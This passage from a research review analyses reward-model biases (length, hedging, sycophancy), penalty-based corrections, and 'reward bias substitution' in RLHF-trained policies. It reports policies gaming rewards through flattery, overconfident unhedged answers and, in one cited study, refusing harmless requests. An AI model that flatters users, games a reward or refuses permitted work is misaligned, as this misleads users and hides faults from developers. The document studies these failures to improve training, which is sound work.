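The four newer models had overcorrected and marked long solutions down. The method recovered much of the accuracy they had lost, although the gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. Their accuracy on short solutions changed by less than a point. DeBERTa's apparent skill disappeared because it had been relying on length.

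Removing the hedging direction also made some reward models better at distinguishing appropriate hedges from inappropriate ones. On PlausibleQA, Skywork-Llama-8B now scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version 74% of the time when it had identified that answer, and 23% of the time when it had not. On mathematics the two figures were 60% and 51%, so the correction there mostly replaced a strong bias against hedging with little preference either way.

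The correction can do harm, depending on its strength and the model. In the test with "low", "medium" and "high" confidence labels, removing the relevant directions completely raised Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but subtracting one and a half times as much reduced it to almost zero. For Skywork-Llama-8B, complete removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. General ability was less affected. Removing the length, position and hedging directions together lowered the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

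The same treatment did not work for agreement. Fein and colleagues removed the direction that separates answers agreeing with the user's suggestion from answers that disagree. The problem is clearest in the results for the Allen Institute's model. The middle column covers questions the reward model could answer by itself, and the last column covers questions it had got wrong.

| Benchmark | Accepts a wrong suggestion, before → after | Accepts a correct suggestion, before → after |
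|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |
| MMLU | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| PlausibleQA | 26.5% → 23.2% | 70.1% → 27.5% |
| BigBench | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |

Helpful agreement collapsed on all four benchmarks, while harmful agreement fell modestly on three and rose on GSM8K. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, but the direction represents agreement in general, so subtracting that single direction can't remove only the harmful kind.

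### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of sycophantic answers:

corrected reward = r − λA

The variable A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's mistake and 0 otherwise. The goal is to find the smallest change to the optimal policy, measured by KL divergence, that keeps such agreement from becoming more common than it was under the reference model.

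The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by exp(−λ/β) and leaves the relative probabilities among those answers alone. With m₁ and m₀ again standing for the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing and other answers, agreement keeps its original share when exp(−λ/β) · m₁ = m₀. Solving for λ gives

λ = β · ln( m₁ / m₀ )

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training would not increase agreement, so λ is zero. In the flattery example, where β is 0.25, m₁ is 54.6 and m₀ is 1, the formula gives λ = 1, which equals the bonus that the reward model had added.

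In less simple cases, λ can differ a lot from the gap in average reward. In the earlier example, agreement always scores 1, while one correction in a hundred scores 5 and the rest score 0. The averages differ by 0.95, but at β = 1 a penalty of 0.09 is enough to keep agreement from rising above its starting level, and at β = 0.5 no penalty is needed. Subtracting the full 0.95 would push agreement well below that level.

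The formula holds agreement at the reference model's level, which may already be high. It also needs a value for each prompt, which requires a good sample of scored answers. The hardest requirement is a reliable detector for A. Using a detector that can't distinguish a user's mistakes from their correct beliefs would penalise agreement with both, with much the same result as removing the agreement direction. On questions of fact, a detector good enough to avoid this could probably be used to reward true answers directly.

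A detector that misses some flattery creates another problem. Suppose it misses one flattering answer in ten, so that undetected flattery makes up 1% of the reference model's answers. With a one-point penalty on the flattery it detects, undetected flattery grows to 36% of the policy's answers, and total flattery to 41%. That is better than the 86% without a penalty, but the developers can't see most of the flattery that remains. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty but did not test it in training.

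### Shorter answers, worse answers

The undetected flattery is a small example of what Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution, in which removing one bias from a reward leads optimisation to exploit another. They demonstrated it with a length penalty.

They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO on chat prompts for 600 steps, with β at 0.02. The reward was the Skywork-Llama-8B score minus λ points for every 100 tokens (this λ sets the length penalty and is unrelated to the agreement penalty). They used three values of λ, with four random seeds for each. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which the models had to answer in their own words while stating how likely they were to be right.

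| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers abandoned after pushback | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and length and MMLU alone would have shown no problem. But at λ = 8 the policy was wrong more often on TriviaQA and stated slightly higher confidence. Its stated confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a right answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. All these changes at λ = 8 were statistically significant. How often the policy backed down under pushback did not change significantly.

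Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the reward model giving hedged answers lower scores. Hedges also add tokens, so a length penalty further rewards the policy for dropping them. The KL penalty does little to prevent this. By the earlier formula, shortening answers from 192 tokens to 170 adds less than 0.01 nats, or about 0.0001 points of penalty at this β.

### How far the experiment goes

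The training runs are good evidence that a length penalty can do unnoticed harm. With no penalty (λ = 0), accuracy and calibration stayed at their pre-training levels, so the damage came from the penalty rather than from reinforcement learning alone. The runs are weaker evidence that the optimisation moved to confidence in particular. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points because accuracy fell by 15 points and stated confidence rose by only 4.

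The penalty also did clear harm only when it made answers shorter than they were before training. At λ = 4, answers were about as long as before training, and the drop in accuracy was within the margin of error. A moderate penalty that only prevents growth might therefore be safe. The runs are not a good test of that, because training capped answers at 256 tokens, which left little room for growth even without a penalty.

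The experiment also does not explain why a model that learned to write shorter chat answers would forget trivia. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the reward model rewarded confidence more as training went on, or whether the policies refused more questions. They used TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of true quality and did not report whether the chat answers got better or worse. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result comes from one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

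Some other evidence also suggests that removing the reward for length leaves other biases for the policy to exploit. Miao and colleagues tried a similar length penalty with PPO on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining exploit was excessive caution, with the policy refusing harmless requests. They did not measure whether the penalty had made refusals more common. In an audit that Lamparth and colleagues cite, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the reward model used in the GRPO runs with edited answers of equal length. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 features that a strong language model judged to be faults, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words.

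Length and agreement may be linked too. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after allowing for differences between models and posts. Explaining to someone why they were wrong takes more words, so a length penalty could lead a policy to endorse users more often, though nobody trained one to test this.

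### Why a fixed set of answers can't reveal a substitution

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a benchmark, a fixed collection of answers that other models wrote. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a collection can show whether the repair succeeded or just replaced one bias with another, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer.

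The proof uses a simple case with three features, here length, confidence and accuracy. Only accuracy matters to the user. The three vary independently in the benchmark's answers, and the reward model adds them together. The repair removes length, so the reward becomes confidence plus accuracy.

What happens in training depends on how the features go together in the reference model's own answers. If each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a bonus for length raises any other feature by its correlation with length, divided by β. Removing the bonus takes that effect away. At β = 1, with correlations of plus or minus 0.5, there are four possible outcomes:

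| Longer answers from the reference model are | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| Less accurate and less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement, with another bias growing |
| More accurate and less confident | +0.5 | −0.5 | Substitution |
| More accurate | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same benchmark and the same two versions of the reward. Only the reference model differs, and benchmark scores don't depend on it, so they are the same in every row. Adding questions about sycophancy or hedging to the benchmark wouldn't help, because those scores wouldn't depend on the reference model either.

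Reward models' scores on fixed answers are still somewhat informative, but they can mislead. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained policies with four reward models, and the one that scored highest on RewardBench produced the weakest policy. However, the policies' averages differed by only 1.2 points, and each came from a single run.

The proof requires benchmark answers that differ from the reference model's. If developers sample answers from the reference model and know β, they can estimate how every feature will change by weighting each answer by exp(r/β), once with the reward before the repair and once with the reward after it. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this estimate fails when the trained policy concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely writes. It should often work for habits as common as padding and flattery.

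### Two repairs under best-of-n

Lamparth and colleagues tested two published corrections for length bias in a setting closer to training. For each prompt, they drew 64 answers from a small Llama model and kept the one the corrected reward model scored highest. One correction was the activation method of Fein and colleagues. The other, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), fits a smooth curve of reward against length across a dataset and subtracts it from the reward.

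On AlpacaEval prompts, the curve reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04, as its designers intended. The result was different within prompts, where the reward model selects answers. The win rates are length-controlled and compare the answers picked by the repaired and unrepaired versions of each reward model.

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts: unrepaired | Curve subtracted | Direction removed | Win rate: curve subtracted | Win rate: direction removed |
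|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |

Subtracting the curve left all four newer reward models preferring shorter answers. In three of them, this preference was stronger than the original length preference, whichever direction that had been. This would be expected if part of the correlation between reward and length across the dataset comes from differences between prompts. If reward rises by 0.3 points per 100 tokens across the dataset but by only 0.1 among answers to the same prompt, subtracting 0.3 leaves a penalty of 0.2 points per 100 tokens among the answers being selected from.

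Removing the activation direction did better overall, but it made the Allen Institute's model pick worse answers, even though the model's correlation with length almost disappeared. The team did not measure confidence or agreement in the selected answers, so it is unclear whether the model lost useful information or moved to another bias. Three people wrote both this comparison and the paper that introduced the activation method, and they ran the rival method at one setting instead of tuning it for each reward model. Most of the differences in win rate are also small.

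### Thirty repairs and the missing measurements

Lamparth and colleagues ask developers to certify a repair by optimising against the reward before and after it, then reporting the change in true quality and in every other bias on a stated list. They recommend including at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two different reference models. They surveyed 30 published repairs and found that none came with all the required results. Five, including the method of Fein and colleagues, lowered true quality in at least one setting. Another 12 were shown to improve a trained or selected policy, but the other biases were not tracked. For the remaining 13, the policy's quality was not measured.

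Unsurprisingly, papers written before the standard existed fail to meet it, and failing it doesn't make a repair harmful. The standard also, oddly, counts any change in another bias as redirection, even a reduction, so a length repair that also reduced flattery would not qualify as a clean success. The more useful finding is that none of the 30 papers measured how confident the policy sounded after the repair, although hedging is one of the first things a length penalty is likely to remove.

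For the length penalty and GR3, the recommended test would show whether short answers keep their warnings, for instance by comparing how often the policy hedges when it is wrong. For *ODIN*, it would show whether the quality head rewards bold text or a confident tone more once the length bonus is gone. Its published results cover win scores, length and four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The students' preference for its answers is evidence of quality, but an assertive tone could also have influenced them. Removing the hedging direction might lead a policy trained afterwards to hedge everything. For the agreement penalty, the test would show whether the policy flatters users in ways the detector misses or contradicts users who are right.

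Best-of-n is a quick way to check whether removing one bias has led to another, since it needs no training, and it can find any substitute that already appears among the n answers. Finding no substitute is weaker evidence than finding one, because full training can spread a habit much further than best-of-n does, as it did with bold text in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. A repair that passes best-of-n therefore still needs at least a short training run, with quality judged by something that doesn't share the reward model's biases.
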